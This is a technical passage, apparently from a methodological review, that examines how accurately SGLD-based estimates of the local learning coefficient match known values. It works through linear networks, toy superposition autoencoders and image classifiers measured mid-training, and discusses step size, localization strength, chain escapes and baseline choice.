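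Lau and colleagues also tested SGLD on a nonlinear network, a ReLU network with under a thousand weights. They compared it with a sampler that uses full gradients and corrects its numerical errors. Both samplers used a step size of 0.00001, and SGLD used batches of 32. The two estimates agreed for datasets from 100 to 100,000 examples. They find this surprising, since minibatches should put SGLD at a disadvantage. But the labels again came from the network itself, without noise, which removes most of that disadvantage. The test also has no exact LLC to compare with, so it can't show that either estimate is correct.

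Furman and Lau used the same property when they followed linear networks through training. Since a mid-training checkpoint usually isn't at a minimum, they replaced the labels at each checkpoint with the network's current outputs, which makes the checkpoint a global minimum. With ε = 0.000001, γ = 1, batches of 128 and only 100 steps, the estimate jumped and the training loss dropped sharply each time the network learned a map of higher rank. Relabeling is a neat way to avoid negative estimates, but the resulting estimate describes how degenerate the network's current function is, not the shape of the loss that SGD is descending.

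### The acceptance probability as a check on step size

The full-gradient sampler in the ReLU test was the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). It proposes a step in the same way as SGLD, then accepts or rejects it at random. Let p be the localized posterior, and let q(w′|w) be the probability density of proposing w′ from w, which is a Gaussian with mean w + (ε/2)∇log p(w) and variance ε in each coordinate. The acceptance probability is

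$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(w')\,q(w\mid w')}{p(w)\,q(w'\mid w)}\right\}$$

For a very small step, going from w to w′ is about as common under p as going back, and α is close to 1. As numerical error grows, one direction becomes more common than the other, and α falls on average. MALA corrects the error exactly by rejecting some steps. Lau and colleagues keep plain SGLD, which accepts every step, and compute α only as a diagnostic. Computing α requires the loss and gradient at both ends of a step, so they suggest doing it for about one step in twenty. They recommend an average α between 0.9 and 0.95.

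Implementations should use the formulas above rather than those printed in the two papers, which have sign errors, omit the localization term and use ε where the SGLD update has ε/2. The printed advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low is also wrong, because low acceptance calls for a smaller step.

On a quadratic loss one can work out what the diagnostic measures. Most terms cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is

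$$-\frac{\varepsilon}{8}\sum_i a_i^2\left(w_i'^2 - w_i^2\right)$$

where aᵢ is again the total pull in direction i. Take the two-direction example at γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, where the step size inflates the stiff direction's contribution by a third. The average acceptance there is 0.92, comfortably inside the recommended range. With a thousand equally stiff directions, an acceptance of 0.9 corresponds to an inflation of only 3%, and with a million to 0.3%. Each direction adds its own random term to the sum, so the same acceptance allows less error per direction when there are more of them. The recommended range is therefore strict for a large network whose stiffness is spread over many directions, and lax for one with a few very stiff directions.

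Acceptance can also be high when the chain is too short. At ε = 0.000001 it is practically 1, but the 4,000-step chain in the earlier table gave an estimate of 0.14 instead of 0.95. The loss trace therefore needs checking too. According to Lau and colleagues, it should be truly flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a significant underestimate.

Lau and colleagues also plot the average acceptance for every linear network in the experiment. Acceptance varies considerably within a single size group, with a tail of low values that may indicate unstable chains. All the networks in a group used the same ε, so this variation suggests that the right step size depends on more than network size.

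The two-weight example shows how this can happen. On the valley w₁w₂ = 1, the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². At (1, 1) it is 2, and at (10, 0.1) it is about 100. The network, the function and the LLC are the same at both points, but the largest stable step size is 50 times smaller at the second. Real groups differ in more ways than this, since the largest one mixes networks of 2 layers with networks of 40. (Lau and colleagues met the extreme case when they rescaled the layers of ReLU networks over eight orders of magnitude, and there they had to give each layer its own step size.)

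### From a known LLC to influence estimates

Linear networks can also serve as a trial run for a different measurement. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of chain as the LLC to estimate how much each training example affects the loss on other examples, and how this changes during training. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together across the draws, giving one example more weight should lower the loss on the other.

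Lee and colleagues used a test network with two layers, 50 hidden units and no biases, which learned which of 15 features each of 8 objects has. The network has 1,150 weights, and Aoyagi's formula gives an LLC of 60 when it is fully trained. They first swept the sampler settings for LLC estimation on this architecture and kept the ranges in which the estimate matched the known value. Based on the results, they preferred a preconditioned sampler to plain SGLD, fixed the preconditioned sampler's two extra constants, and narrowed the range of γ.

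Matching the LLC still left many settings to choose from. For the influence estimates, they swept the step size ε from 0.0000001 to 0.01, β from 10 to 10,000 and γ from 0.01 to a million. To choose among these, they used retraining as a second known answer. They retrained the network with one example left out, recorded how the losses on the other examples changed over training, and compared that curve with the estimated influence. The main result uses the setting with the highest correlation, ε = 0.001, β = 1,000 and γ = 5,000. In general, estimates with strong localization and small steps agreed best with retraining, and β mattered less.

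With 8 examples, β = 1,000 means nβ = 8,000, so γ/nβ is about 0.6. On a quadratic loss, every direction with a curvature below 0.6 would contribute less than half of its share to an LLC estimate. That may be harmless when measuring influence, which concerns how losses vary together rather than their total rise. A setting chosen for one quantity therefore may not suit the other, even with the same network and sampler.

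The published agreement with retraining is partly due to selection, since Lee and colleagues picked the setting that agreed best. This is less worrying because the correlation changed smoothly as they varied the settings, so the chosen one isn't an isolated lucky point, and because a separate analytical calculation of influence in the same network gives similar curves.

### Reduced-rank regression and a drifting estimate

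Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, propose cheaper measures of degeneracy and compare them with LLC estimates. Their first test case is reduced-rank regression, a linear network with just two matrices. For M inputs, N outputs, H hidden units and a true matrix of rank r, the exact coefficient in all their cases is

$$\lambda = \frac{NH + Mr - Hr}{2}$$

They fixed M = 10 and N = 5 and varied H and r, which gave 14 combinations with coefficients from 9 to 25. The lowest coefficient, 9, comes from a network with 30 weights. A quadratic bowl with as many parameters would have a coefficient of 15.

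Tuning the step size and γ to match the known coefficient gave ε = 0.001 and γ = 5. With these settings, the estimates averaged 99% of the exact values and ranged from 61% to 103%. The average is close to 100% despite the low end of the range because one bad case among fourteen combinations hardly changes it. If one combination is at 61%, the other thirteen must average about 102%.

The same estimates ranked the 14 cases only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.717 (1 would be the exact order). Some of the errors must have been larger than one percent, because neighbouring coefficients differ by at least 2%, apart from one exact tie, and smaller errors could not swap them. Shirodkar and Narayanan are therefore at most partly right to blame near-ties that errors under one percent could reshuffle.

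Another setting, with the same step size but γ = 300, ranked the cases much better, at 0.978. Shirodkar and Narayanan had chosen it without looking at the known values, because it had the least variation among the settings that passed their convergence checks. According to the quadratic formula, making γ 60 times larger must lower the estimates, but it can preserve their order if total curvature grows with the coefficient. The ranking is weak evidence in any case, because multiplying H by r gives 0.991, as Shirodkar and Narayanan point out.

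Their second test case has three matrices, 20 inputs, 20 outputs and a true matrix of rank 16 to 19. Once the hidden layers are wider than 20, the global coefficient is 200 regardless of width and rank. One setting, calibrated at width 64 and reused for every network, gave estimates between about 3.7 and 6.7. The estimates also changed with width. At rank 19, the average rose from 4.88 at width 32 to 6.70 at width 128.

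Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute this to the difference between local and global coefficients. The formula gives the global coefficient, which has to stay constant as the network gets wider. SGLD measures the local coefficient at the trained weights, and that can change with width. This difference could explain some drift above 200 but not an estimate of 5, because the global coefficient is the lowest of the local ones. If training reached a global minimum, its LLC is at least 200 and the estimate is at least 30 times too low. If training stopped somewhere else, the result isn't evidence about the LLC of a global minimum.

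Excessive localization is a more likely cause of the low values. The formula for a quadratic loss predicts an estimate of 5 instead of 200 if the loss supplies about 2.5% of the restoring force and the localization term supplies the rest. A chain this strongly localized still passes convergence checks and gives the same estimate when run nine times longer.

Shirodkar and Narayanan tested whether recalibration removes the drift. Keeping γ at 100 and choosing the step size separately for each network gave estimates from 0.16 to 0.50. Choosing both settings freely gave 0.014 to 0.081, mostly with γ between 300 and 1,000. The relative drift grew each time, and they conclude that it reflects the local coefficient itself rather than the calibration. But they chose all these calibrations for low variation between estimates, which they acknowledge favours chains that are localized too strongly. They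 did not tune any of them to match the known value of 200, although that approach had worked for two matrices.

The paper gives two different settings for the original readings, ε = 0.0001 with γ = 100 and ε = 0.001 with γ = 300. Whichever is right, the first recalibration either enlarged the step or weakened the localization. On a quadratic loss, either change raises the estimate, but here the estimate fell by more than a factor of ten. One possible explanation is that the trained weights were not quite at a minimum, so chains that could move farther found lower losses.

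### How much a match proves

A match on a single network proves little, because errors can cancel, as they did in the two-direction example near ε = 0.0065. The estimator has at least three settings to adjust and only one known value to match, so reporting that it recovers the value used to tune it is circular.

The test is more convincing when one setting has to work for many networks with different coefficients, because errors that cancel in one network are unlikely to cancel in all of them. Lau and colleagues come close to this by using one setting for each group of up to 100 networks. They also chose their settings using acceptance and loss traces, which don't require the exact answer. But these rules came from experience with linear networks, so the networks aren't entirely independent evidence for them. The 99% recovery in reduced-rank regression is weaker evidence because the known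 values guided the choice of setting, though even that tuning couldn't mask the failure at 61%.

The numerical settings don't carry over. The linear networks needed different step sizes in different groups, and a single ε suited some members of a group better than others. Furman and Lau make a more modest claim. They compare the known values to feedback in experimental physics, which helps people learn good procedure that they can then follow where no answer is available. That seems reasonable for errors that look the same in any network, such as instability or a trace that is still rising, but it is less reassuring for γ. In reduced-rank regression, comparison with the known value favoured γ = 5, while the checks available without it favoured γ = 300, and the traces of a well-converged chain don't show which setting gives the more accurate estimate.

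It is still unknown whether the estimator is accurate for nonlinear networks, and Furman and Lau expect this to remain so until mathematicians can derive exact coefficients for such networks. Until then, linear networks could provide a harder test than they have so far. One could add label noise, use the nβ, batch size and chain length intended for the real network, tune on some widths and depths, and report the errors only on the others.

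## Toy models of superposition: chains that leave the minimum

The linear networks fitted their labels exactly at their generating weights, so no chain could reach a loss below the baseline. An ordinary trained network often has weights with lower loss nearby. If a chain escapes to them, the average sampled loss drops, and the LLC estimate can be too low or even negative.

A small autoencoder is good for studying chains that leave the minimum, because researchers know many of its critical points (weights where the gradient is zero) and the loss at each.

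### The autoencoder and its polygons

Anthropic researchers introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has hidden dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed a version with six inputs, two hidden units and six outputs:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

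W has two rows and six columns, and b holds six biases, so there are 18 weights. Each training example has a single nonzero input, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction.

Each column of W is a vector in the plane that represents one input. At many critical points, these vectors form a regular polygon. The 6-gon represents all six inputs. The 5-gon represents five, and the sixth output is dead, meaning that it stays at zero for every input. In some 4-gons, one or more of the four vertices are also dead because their biases are strongly negative. By Chen and colleagues' formula, each dead vertex adds 1/18, or about 0.056, to the loss.

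For the 5-gon and 6-gon, the LLC is half the number of parameter directions that change the loss. Rotating the 6-gon leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 of the 18 directions count and the LLC is 8.5. In the 5-gon, the dead output's column and bias can also vary without changing the loss, which removes three more directions and gives an LLC of 7. If that bias is positive, however, it has to equal 1/12, the column has to be zero, and the LLC is again 8.5.

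The 4-gons are harder because the curvature there depends on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues have no exact LLCs for them with six inputs. The 4-gon with all four vertices dead and no positive biases is an easy exception. Every output stays at zero near it, so the loss is constant there and the LLC is 0.

### One setting for a whole training run

Chen and colleagues trained the autoencoder on 1,000 examples for 4,500 epochs and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. Training moves from one critical point to another, and nobody can tell in advance which ones a run will visit. They therefore used the same settings throughout, with ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps on full-batch gradients. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 145.

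Several of the critical points with higher loss got negative estimates. Chen and colleagues blame the step size, which let the chain itself cross to a state of lower loss. (A slope at the reference point can also make an estimate negative, but that is a different problem.) If a chain settles at a new critical point whose loss is lower by ΔL, the estimate becomes roughly

$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda_{\text{new}} - n\beta\,\Delta L$$

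Suppose a chain starts at the 4-gon with four dead vertices and settles at the one with none. The loss falls by 0.222, which lowers the estimate by 32 when nβ = 145. The second 4-gon has an LLC of about 5, so the estimate would be about −27.

The step size is well within the stability limit from the quadratic example. For a live vertex of a 4-gon, the length of the arrow and the bias give two directions with curvatures of about 0.73 and 0.05. At the fixed setting εa is then about 0.1, and the limit is 4. The chain more likely leaves the minimum because of how far it travels. The weights of a dead output don't affect the loss, so the noise moves them freely. After 500 steps they have a standard deviation of about 0.6, compared with a length of 1 for a live arrow in a 4-gon. At some point the dead output starts responding to its own input, and the gradient then pulls it towards lower loss without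 the chain having to cross a barrier.

Chen and colleagues point out that even the negative estimates rank the critical points correctly, with lower values for more degenerate ones. I would not read much into this ranking. An escaped chain's estimate falls with ΔL, and in this network the points with the highest loss also tend to have the lowest LLC, so differences in loss alone could produce the correct ranking.

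Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, also used one setting to follow 60 toy models of superposition through training, with ε = 0.0005, γ = 1 and 400 steps. The experiment tested whether the time between two transitions depends on the change in free energy, which combines the loss and the LLC. The result was inconclusive, and the sign of the trend depended on how transitions were detected. Chains leaving the minimum could have added further error. Lakkapragada tuned the sampler for numerical stability, but a stable chain can still leave the minimum, and with these settings noise alone moves a free weight by about 0.4.

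### The repair

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues estimated the LLC again at 18 known critical points, this time with n = 5,000 (so nβ is about 587), γ = 0.1 and 10,000 steps. They sorted the points into groups of three with similar loss and chose a step size by hand for each group.

They ran 10 independent chains from each critical point. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the samples had a lower loss than the critical point, and calculated the mean and standard deviation from the remaining chains. They chose the step sizes so that most chains in each group passed this test.

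The table shows eight of the 18 points. The last column is the typical distance that noise alone moves a free weight over the whole chain.

| Critical point | Loss | Exact LLC | LLC estimate (standard deviation) | Step size ε | Free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gon, four dead vertices | 0.333 | 0 | 0.000 (0.00) | 0.0000005 | 0.07 |
| 4-gon, three dead | 0.278 | unknown | 1.024 (0.74) | 0.000001 | 0.10 |
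| 4-gon, two dead | 0.222 | unknown | 1.689 (0.88) | 0.000001 | 0.10 |
| 4-gon, one dead | 0.167 | unknown | 2.991 (0.35) | 0.000005 | 0.22 |
| 4-gon, none dead | 0.111 | unknown | 5.297 (0.04) | 0.00001 | 0.32 |
| 5-gon | 0.069 | 7 | 7.705 (0.85) | 0.00005 | 0.7 |
| 5-gon, positive sixth bias | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.906 (1.27) | 0.00005 | 0.7 |
| 6-gon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.027 (0.59) | 0.00005 | 0.7 |

The negative estimates are gone. Chen and colleagues call the estimates for the last three points close to theory, though they are 6–17% too high. Step-size error should be only about 1% here, so it probably isn't the reason.

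The product of the step size and the number of steps determines how far a free weight moves. It was 0.5 at the original fixed setting and is also 0.5 for the 5-gons and the 6-gon, where the step is 20 times smaller and the chain 20 times longer. For the 4-gon with four dead vertices it is 0.005. So the chains from high-loss points stay close mainly because they stop early. The spring is ten times weaker than before and has almost no effect over such short distances.

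### The cost of smaller steps

A chain that barely moves may not have time to explore the soft directions. The two directions of a live vertex, with curvatures 0.73 and 0.05, should together contribute 1 to the estimate. At ε = 0.000001, the quadratic formula, averaged over all 10,000 steps, gives 77% of the stiff direction's contribution and 14% of the soft one's, for a total of 0.45. At ε = 0.00005, the total would be 0.96.

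The low estimates for 4-gons with dead vertices may therefore be partly an effect of the small steps. One of them, 1.689, looks too low. Chen and colleagues' calculations give an LLC of at least 2 for a 4-gon with two dead vertices when there are only four inputs, and adding two more dead outputs can't lower it. But the standard deviation between chains is 0.88, so the low estimate could also be chance.

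The 5% test can't reveal this problem. A chain with a step size of practically zero never goes below the baseline and always passes, so choosing the step size by the pass rate favours steps that are too small.

### Discarding chains

Discarding escaped chains is reasonable, since they no longer sample the neighbourhood of w*. But the surviving chains are a selected group, and their standard deviation leaves out the failures. Chen and colleagues don't report how many chains each row keeps. The standard deviation of 0.04 for the ordinary 4-gon is suspiciously low compared with 1.53 and 0.99 for the other two points in its group, perhaps because very few chains survived.

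Lau and colleagues also removed negative and divergent estimates by hand in their experiments with image classifiers. They say these cases were rare and that removing them only widened the error bars. Chen and colleagues' test is better than removing estimates by their sign because it uses the individual draws and can flag a chain whose average is still positive.

The test needs a loss without minibatch noise. At the 4-gon with four dead vertices, a healthy chain's loss never changes, but the loss on a random batch of 500 examples varies with a standard deviation of about 0.013. With minibatch losses, about half the draws would fall below the baseline, so every healthy chain would fail. Timaeus provides a loss-statistics tool in the devinterp library that returns `percent_neg_steps`. Judging by its name, this is the percentage that the 5% test needs, but the library normally records minibatch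 losses.

### Partial escapes

A full escape is usually easy to see in a loss trace when the baseline is drawn as a horizontal line. Chen and colleagues show an example where the loss drops through this line to a lower level. With the repaired settings, the loss of a chain that stays at the ordinary 4-gon would fluctuate around 0.120, just above its baseline of 0.111. If the chain crossed to the 5-gon, its loss would fall to about 0.081, a drop roughly ten times the size of its normal fluctuations.

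The estimate itself can hide the same event. Suppose the chain spends a fraction f of its draws at the 5-gon, where nβΔL is 25 and the LLC is 7. Those draws average about 7 − 25 = −18, while the others average 5.3.

| Fraction of draws after the escape | LLC estimate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3 |
| 5% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 0.7 |
| 30% | −1.7 |

At 10% the estimate is 3.0, almost exactly the table's value for a 4-gon with one dead vertex, so a reader could not spot the error from the number alone. Even at 5%, which the test allows, the estimate is more than a fifth too low.

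A smaller nβ makes the sign of the estimate even less useful. At the original nβ of 145, a chain that spent all its draws at the 5-gon would give an estimate of 7 − 6.1 = 0.9, which is still positive.

Some escapes are hard to see in the trace too. If a chain moves from the 5-gon to the version with a positive sixth bias, the loss at the critical point is only 0.007 lower, and the higher LLC there offsets part of the drop in sampled loss. With the repaired settings, the average sampled loss would fall by about 0.004, no more than the normal fluctuations, and the estimate would be 4.4 instead of 7. Only about 4% of the draws would be below the baseline, so the chain could stay under the test's 5% threshold even after leaving the 5-gon completely. The table's estimate of 7.7 gives no sign that this happened often.

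### Smaller steps or a stronger spring

For chains that fall to lower loss, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually reducing ε while lengthening the chain. This advice suits escapes caused by numerical error. It doesn't help when noise carries the chain across a flat region, because halving ε and doubling the number of steps leaves the distance it travels unchanged. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* relies more on γ and recommends the smallest value that still prevents escapes.

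One can estimate how strong the spring must be. Suppose the lower critical point is at a distance D from w*. Ignoring differences in volume, the localized posterior stops favouring it once the spring's penalty exceeds the gain in loss:

$$\frac{\gamma}{n\beta} > \frac{2\,\Delta L}{D^2}$$

A dead vertex with length 0.5 and bias −0.5 has to reach length 1 and bias 0 to become live, so D² is 0.5. With ΔL = 0.056, γ/nβ must be above 0.22, which means a γ of about 130 in the repaired runs. The two directions of a live vertex would then contribute 0.48 instead of 1, about as bad as the 0.45 from the small steps. Raising nβ doesn't help, because γ has to rise with it.

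A larger nβ helps when the chain is short. It makes the soft directions relax faster, while the noise takes as long as before to carry a dead output to the edge of its flat region. The measurement can then finish before the chain escapes. In this example the edge is about 0.17 away. At ε = 0.000001 and nβ = 587, the noise takes about 28,000 steps to cover that distance, which is too few for the soft direction, which takes about 33,000 steps to relax. With an nβ ten times larger, the soft direction would relax in about 3,300 steps. The usual drawbacks of a large nβ, smaller steps and more minibatch noise, might then apply.

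For this autoencoder, limiting the total distance and raising nβ looks better than using a strong spring, although Chen and colleagues didn't compare the two. The spring does have the practical advantage of defining a distribution that a long chain can converge to, whereas an estimate from a chain stopped before it escapes depends on when it was stopped.

Ji and colleagues avoid this choice by restricting the draws to an explicit region in which the network's predictions stay nearly the same. Lower-loss weights outside the region cannot affect the average, so the localization term no longer has to be strong enough to keep the chain from escaping. The user must still decide where the region's boundary goes, and the estimate may depend on that decision, but the decision is at least a stated part of the measurement.

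## Image classifiers measured in mid-training

Researchers often estimate the LLC at many checkpoints of one training run to see when the network changes. Most of these checkpoints are not minima, because the loss still slopes downward there. The LLC assumes a local minimum, but the estimator gives a number at any weights. In mid-training, that number can be negative even if no chain escapes.

Lau and colleagues followed ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, as it learned to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They calibrated the sampler once for each set of training runs and kept those settings at every checkpoint so that they could compare the estimates. Negative estimates could arise under these fixed settings, and they removed them by hand.

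### A slope without curvature

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, a single-author preprint by Yingjia Cai, works out the simplest case. Suppose the loss near w* is a tilted plane with gradient g:

$$L(w^*+x) = L(w^*) + g\cdot x$$

The localized posterior is then proportional to exp{−nβ g·x − (γ/2)‖x‖²}. Completing the square turns this into a Gaussian with variance 1/γ in every direction and mean

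$$\bar{x} = -\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\,g$$

At this point the pull of the spring balances the pull of the loss. The spread around it doesn't affect the average loss, since gains and losses on a plane cancel. The average loss is therefore below the baseline by nβ‖g‖²/γ, and multiplying by nβ gives

$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta)^2\lVert g\rVert^2}{\gamma}$$

With a gradient norm of 0.01 and γ = 1, the estimate is −1 at nβ = 100 and −100 at nβ = 1,000. The formula gives about −520,000 at nβ = 72,000, but it is unreliable there because the posterior would be centred 720 away from w*, and no real loss is a plane over that distance. If the loss cannot go below zero, as with cross-entropy, the estimate is never lower than −nβL(w*).

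A negative estimate can occur even when w* is a true local minimum, because the chain can escape from it. The conclusion in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) that a negative estimate means w* is not a minimum is therefore too strong.

### Adding curvature

Cai's appendix adds curvature to the slope. Let gᵢ be the gradient in direction i and hᵢ the curvature, with aᵢ = nβhᵢ + γ as before. Rewriting the appendix's result in this notation, direction i contributes

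$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h_i}{a_i} \;-\; \frac{(n\beta g_i)^2\,(a_i+\gamma)}{2a_i^2}$$

The first term is the contribution at a minimum, and the second is the effect of the slope. If nearly all of the pull comes from the loss, the second term becomes nβ·gᵢ²/(2hᵢ), where gᵢ²/(2hᵢ) is the checkpoint's height above the bottom of the parabola. The estimate for a checkpoint that sits ΔL above the bottom of its own basin is therefore lower by nβΔL. An escape lowers the estimate by the same amount for the same drop in loss, but here the chain has no barrier to cross.

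A nonzero gradient distorts the estimate most in directions with low curvature. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and a gradient of 0.01, a direction with curvature 1 has its minimum 0.01 away and contributes 0.45, instead of the 0.50 it would contribute with no gradient. A direction with curvature 0.001 has its minimum 10 away and contributes −37.

At a mid-training checkpoint, the loss can also curve downwards in some directions. The formula then holds only if γ is larger than nβ|hᵢ|, so at nβ = 1,000 a curvature of −0.01 requires a γ above 10. With a smaller γ, the chain moves downhill until the loss curves upwards again, and the quadratic approximation no longer describes its behavior.

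The start of the loss trace gives a clue to the size of the slope. Ignoring higher-order effects, the first step changes the loss on average by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\sum_i h_i - n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2\right)$$

The injected noise raises the loss through the total curvature, and the gradient lowers it. A sampled loss that falls from the first steps therefore suggests a slope, whereas the loss of an escaping chain usually settles above the baseline before dropping. The two can still look alike, because stiff directions may raise the loss within a few steps before a slope in a soft direction slowly lowers it. Computing the gradient norm ‖g‖ at the checkpoint is a better check if it is done on the full dataset, since minibatch noise makes the norm too large.

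### The chain continues the training

Without the noise and localization terms, an SGLD step is an ordinary gradient step with learning rate εnβ/2. A chain started where the loss gradient is nonzero therefore keeps training the network, and one can estimate by how much.

For ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used ε = 0.0000002, γ = 1 and batches of 2,048, and discarded the first 90% of each chain. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600 and the chain's learning rate is about 0.00046. One set of training runs varied the batch size and used SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, with checkpoints 2,500 steps apart. The chains for these runs had 2,500 steps, equivalent to about 115 steps of the original training. If the loss falls steadily by 0.1 between two checkpoints, the chain lowers it by about 0.005, which lowers the estimate by about 21. Early in training the loss can fall much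 faster than that. With γ = 1, the spring barely limits this drop, because 2,500 steps this small are too few for it to have much effect.

Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy, and Lau and colleagues conclude that these settings favour simpler networks. But these settings also make SGD noisier, which can keep the weights further above the bottom of their basin, and this alone would lower the estimate.

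The lower limit on the estimate shows that the objection matters less when training loss is close to zero. Training loss reached zero in most of the runs. A checkpoint with a loss of 0.001 can be at most 0.001 above the minimum, which lowers the estimate by at most 4.6. Estimates from the end of those runs are therefore fairly safe, but comparisons between runs in mid-training are not, unless the runs also have similar gradients.

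### Why strong localization gives stable curves

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the estimator throughout the training of small transformers. They obtained stable estimates at all checkpoints as long as the localization was strong enough. They find this surprising, because one would expect the chains to explore directions in which the loss falls. They tentatively suggest that the procedure may give the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights, but they leave the question open.

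The formulas above suggest a simpler explanation. When the spring dominates in every direction, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_i h_i - n\beta\lVert g\rVert^2\right)$$

Increasing γ shrinks the error from the slope and keeps the chain from diverging where the loss curves downwards, but it also shrinks the contribution of the curvature by the same factor. Once the localization term dominates, increasing γ further brings a negative estimate closer to zero but can't make it positive, whereas lowering nβ can.

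Hoogland and colleagues used strong localization and a small nβ. For their two-layer language model, the text gives γ = 100 (a table gives 200), and the batch-size rule gives an nβ of about 22. If the loss were linear, even a gradient norm of 1 would lower the estimate by only about 5 at γ = 100. With γ = 1 and nβ = 72,000, the same gradient would move the chain downhill until the loss stopped falling.

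The drawback, as on the quadratic loss, is that directions with low curvature contribute very little. At γ = 100 and nβ = 22, a direction needs a curvature of about 4.6 to contribute half of its share. In the extreme case, the estimate reflects only the total curvature (the trace of the Hessian), minus a reduction due to the slope.

The published LLC curves reflect more than curvature. Hoogland and colleagues compared estimates of the LLC and the Hessian trace for a transformer trained on linear regression. Both rose at first, but from about training step 20,000 the Hessian trace fell while the LLC estimate kept rising. Curvature statistics also missed three of the four boundaries between training stages that the LLC estimates marked. LLC estimates can therefore be useful for finding changes during training, but their stability is not evidence that they are close to the LLC of a nearby minimum,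 because strong localization would make almost any estimate stable.

### Three baselines for the same chains

If the checkpoint isn't a minimum, one could subtract a different baseline loss. Cai tested this on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Cai trained five three-layer ReLU networks, each from its own random initialization, for 100 epochs using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01. At every epoch, five chains started from the saved weights, with nβ = 10,000, gradient batches of 1,024 and a step size that converts to ε = 0.00001. The default configuration runs each chain for 100,000 steps and discards the first 30%.

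In the main experiment, Cai sets the localization strength γ so that the localization term alone would give each weight a standard deviation equal to the network's root-mean-square weight. If that is 0.03, γ is about 1,100. Further runs at epochs 1, 40 and 100 used half, twice and four times this standard deviation, so the four scales cover a 64-fold range of γ. Since the root-mean-square weight changes during training, γ also changes from one checkpoint to the next.

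The preprint compares three baselines:

- the training loss at the checkpoint itself, which is the usual choice;
- the lowest loss among the retained draws of the same chain;
- the lowest loss among the retained draws of the chain from the final checkpoint, which is different from the final checkpoint's own loss.

The table gives averages over the five networks at the main scale. The average sampled loss can be calculated from the training loss and the first estimate.

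| Epoch | Training loss | Average sampled loss | Estimate, checkpoint baseline | Estimate, lowest loss on the path | Estimate, lowest loss on the final path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.303 | 0.751 | −15,513 | 319 | 7,069 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.477 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 |
| 8 | 0.249 | 0.249 | −3 | 189 | 2,045 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 0.095 | 253 | 117 | 503 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 373 | 91 | 91 |

In the first row, the chain trained the network. It started from random weights with a loss of 2.30 and reached an average loss of 0.75, slightly lower than the network's loss after its first epoch. The chain's learning rate was 0.05, five times that of SGD, and even fairly strong localization didn't prevent this.

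All three estimates in a row use the same draws and differ only in the baseline loss subtracted. Between epochs 40 and 100, the estimate rises by 121 with the checkpoint baseline, falls by 26 with the lowest loss on the path, and falls by 412 with the lowest loss on the final path. A researcher could therefore report that the network became more complex or less complex, depending on the baseline.

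Neither replacement solves the problem. Using the lowest loss on the path as the baseline makes every estimate positive by construction, but in a large network the chain never gets near the minimum. At epoch 100 its lowest retained loss is about 0.045, nearly three times the loss at the checkpoint where it started. In a small network the baseline can instead be too low. In Cai's test on L = u², random noise added to the recorded losses put the lowest one about 0.001 below the true minimum. At nβ = 10,000 this gave an estimate of 11.0, compared with 0.53 when the baseline and the losses were exact.

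The final-path baseline mostly adds the later fall in loss to the estimate. At epoch 1, the sampled loss is about 0.43 above the level the network reaches much later, and multiplying this difference by nβ gives more than 4,000. The checkpoint baseline is still the best of the three because its error has a known cause, and one can report the gradient norm alongside the estimate. However, a value computed at a steep checkpoint does not estimate the LLC, whether it is positive or negative.

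*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) removes the slope by replacing the loss with the KL divergence, which measures how far the altered network's predictions differ from those of the original. The KL divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. The paper presents this as a way to study networks far from minima of the ordinary loss without adding a localization term. Like the relabeling of linear networks, this method describes the current function, not the training loss.

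### How minibatches enter

An estimator based on the variance of the sampled loss also needs no baseline, because subtracting a constant from every loss leaves the variance unchanged. For an exact power law, the gamma distribution underlying the ordinary estimator has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance by (nβ)² gives λ. Toru Imai proposed an estimator of this kind in 2019.

The variance estimate doesn't remove the effect of the slope. On a tilted plane, it is +(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, the same size as the error in the ordinary estimate but positive. It is also much more sensitive to minibatch noise. A loss recorded on a random batch equals the true loss plus an error, and the variance of that error adds to the variance between draws. Cai estimates this added variance by evaluating the same weights on many independent batches, then subtracts it.

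At epoch 40, noise accounted for 77.5% of the raw variance estimate, and subtracting it reduced the estimate from 801 to 180. Each draw already used 512 batches of 64 images, so the noise left in the recorded loss had a standard deviation of only about 0.0025. Multiplying the square of that by (nβ)², which is 100 million, gives the 621 that Cai subtracts.

The correction also changes the shape of the curve. From epoch 40 to epoch 100, the raw estimate fell in all five networks, while the corrected estimate rose in value from 180 to 228. The corrected estimate fell early and rose late in 19 of the 20 combinations of five networks and four localization scales. The exception was at the weakest localization.

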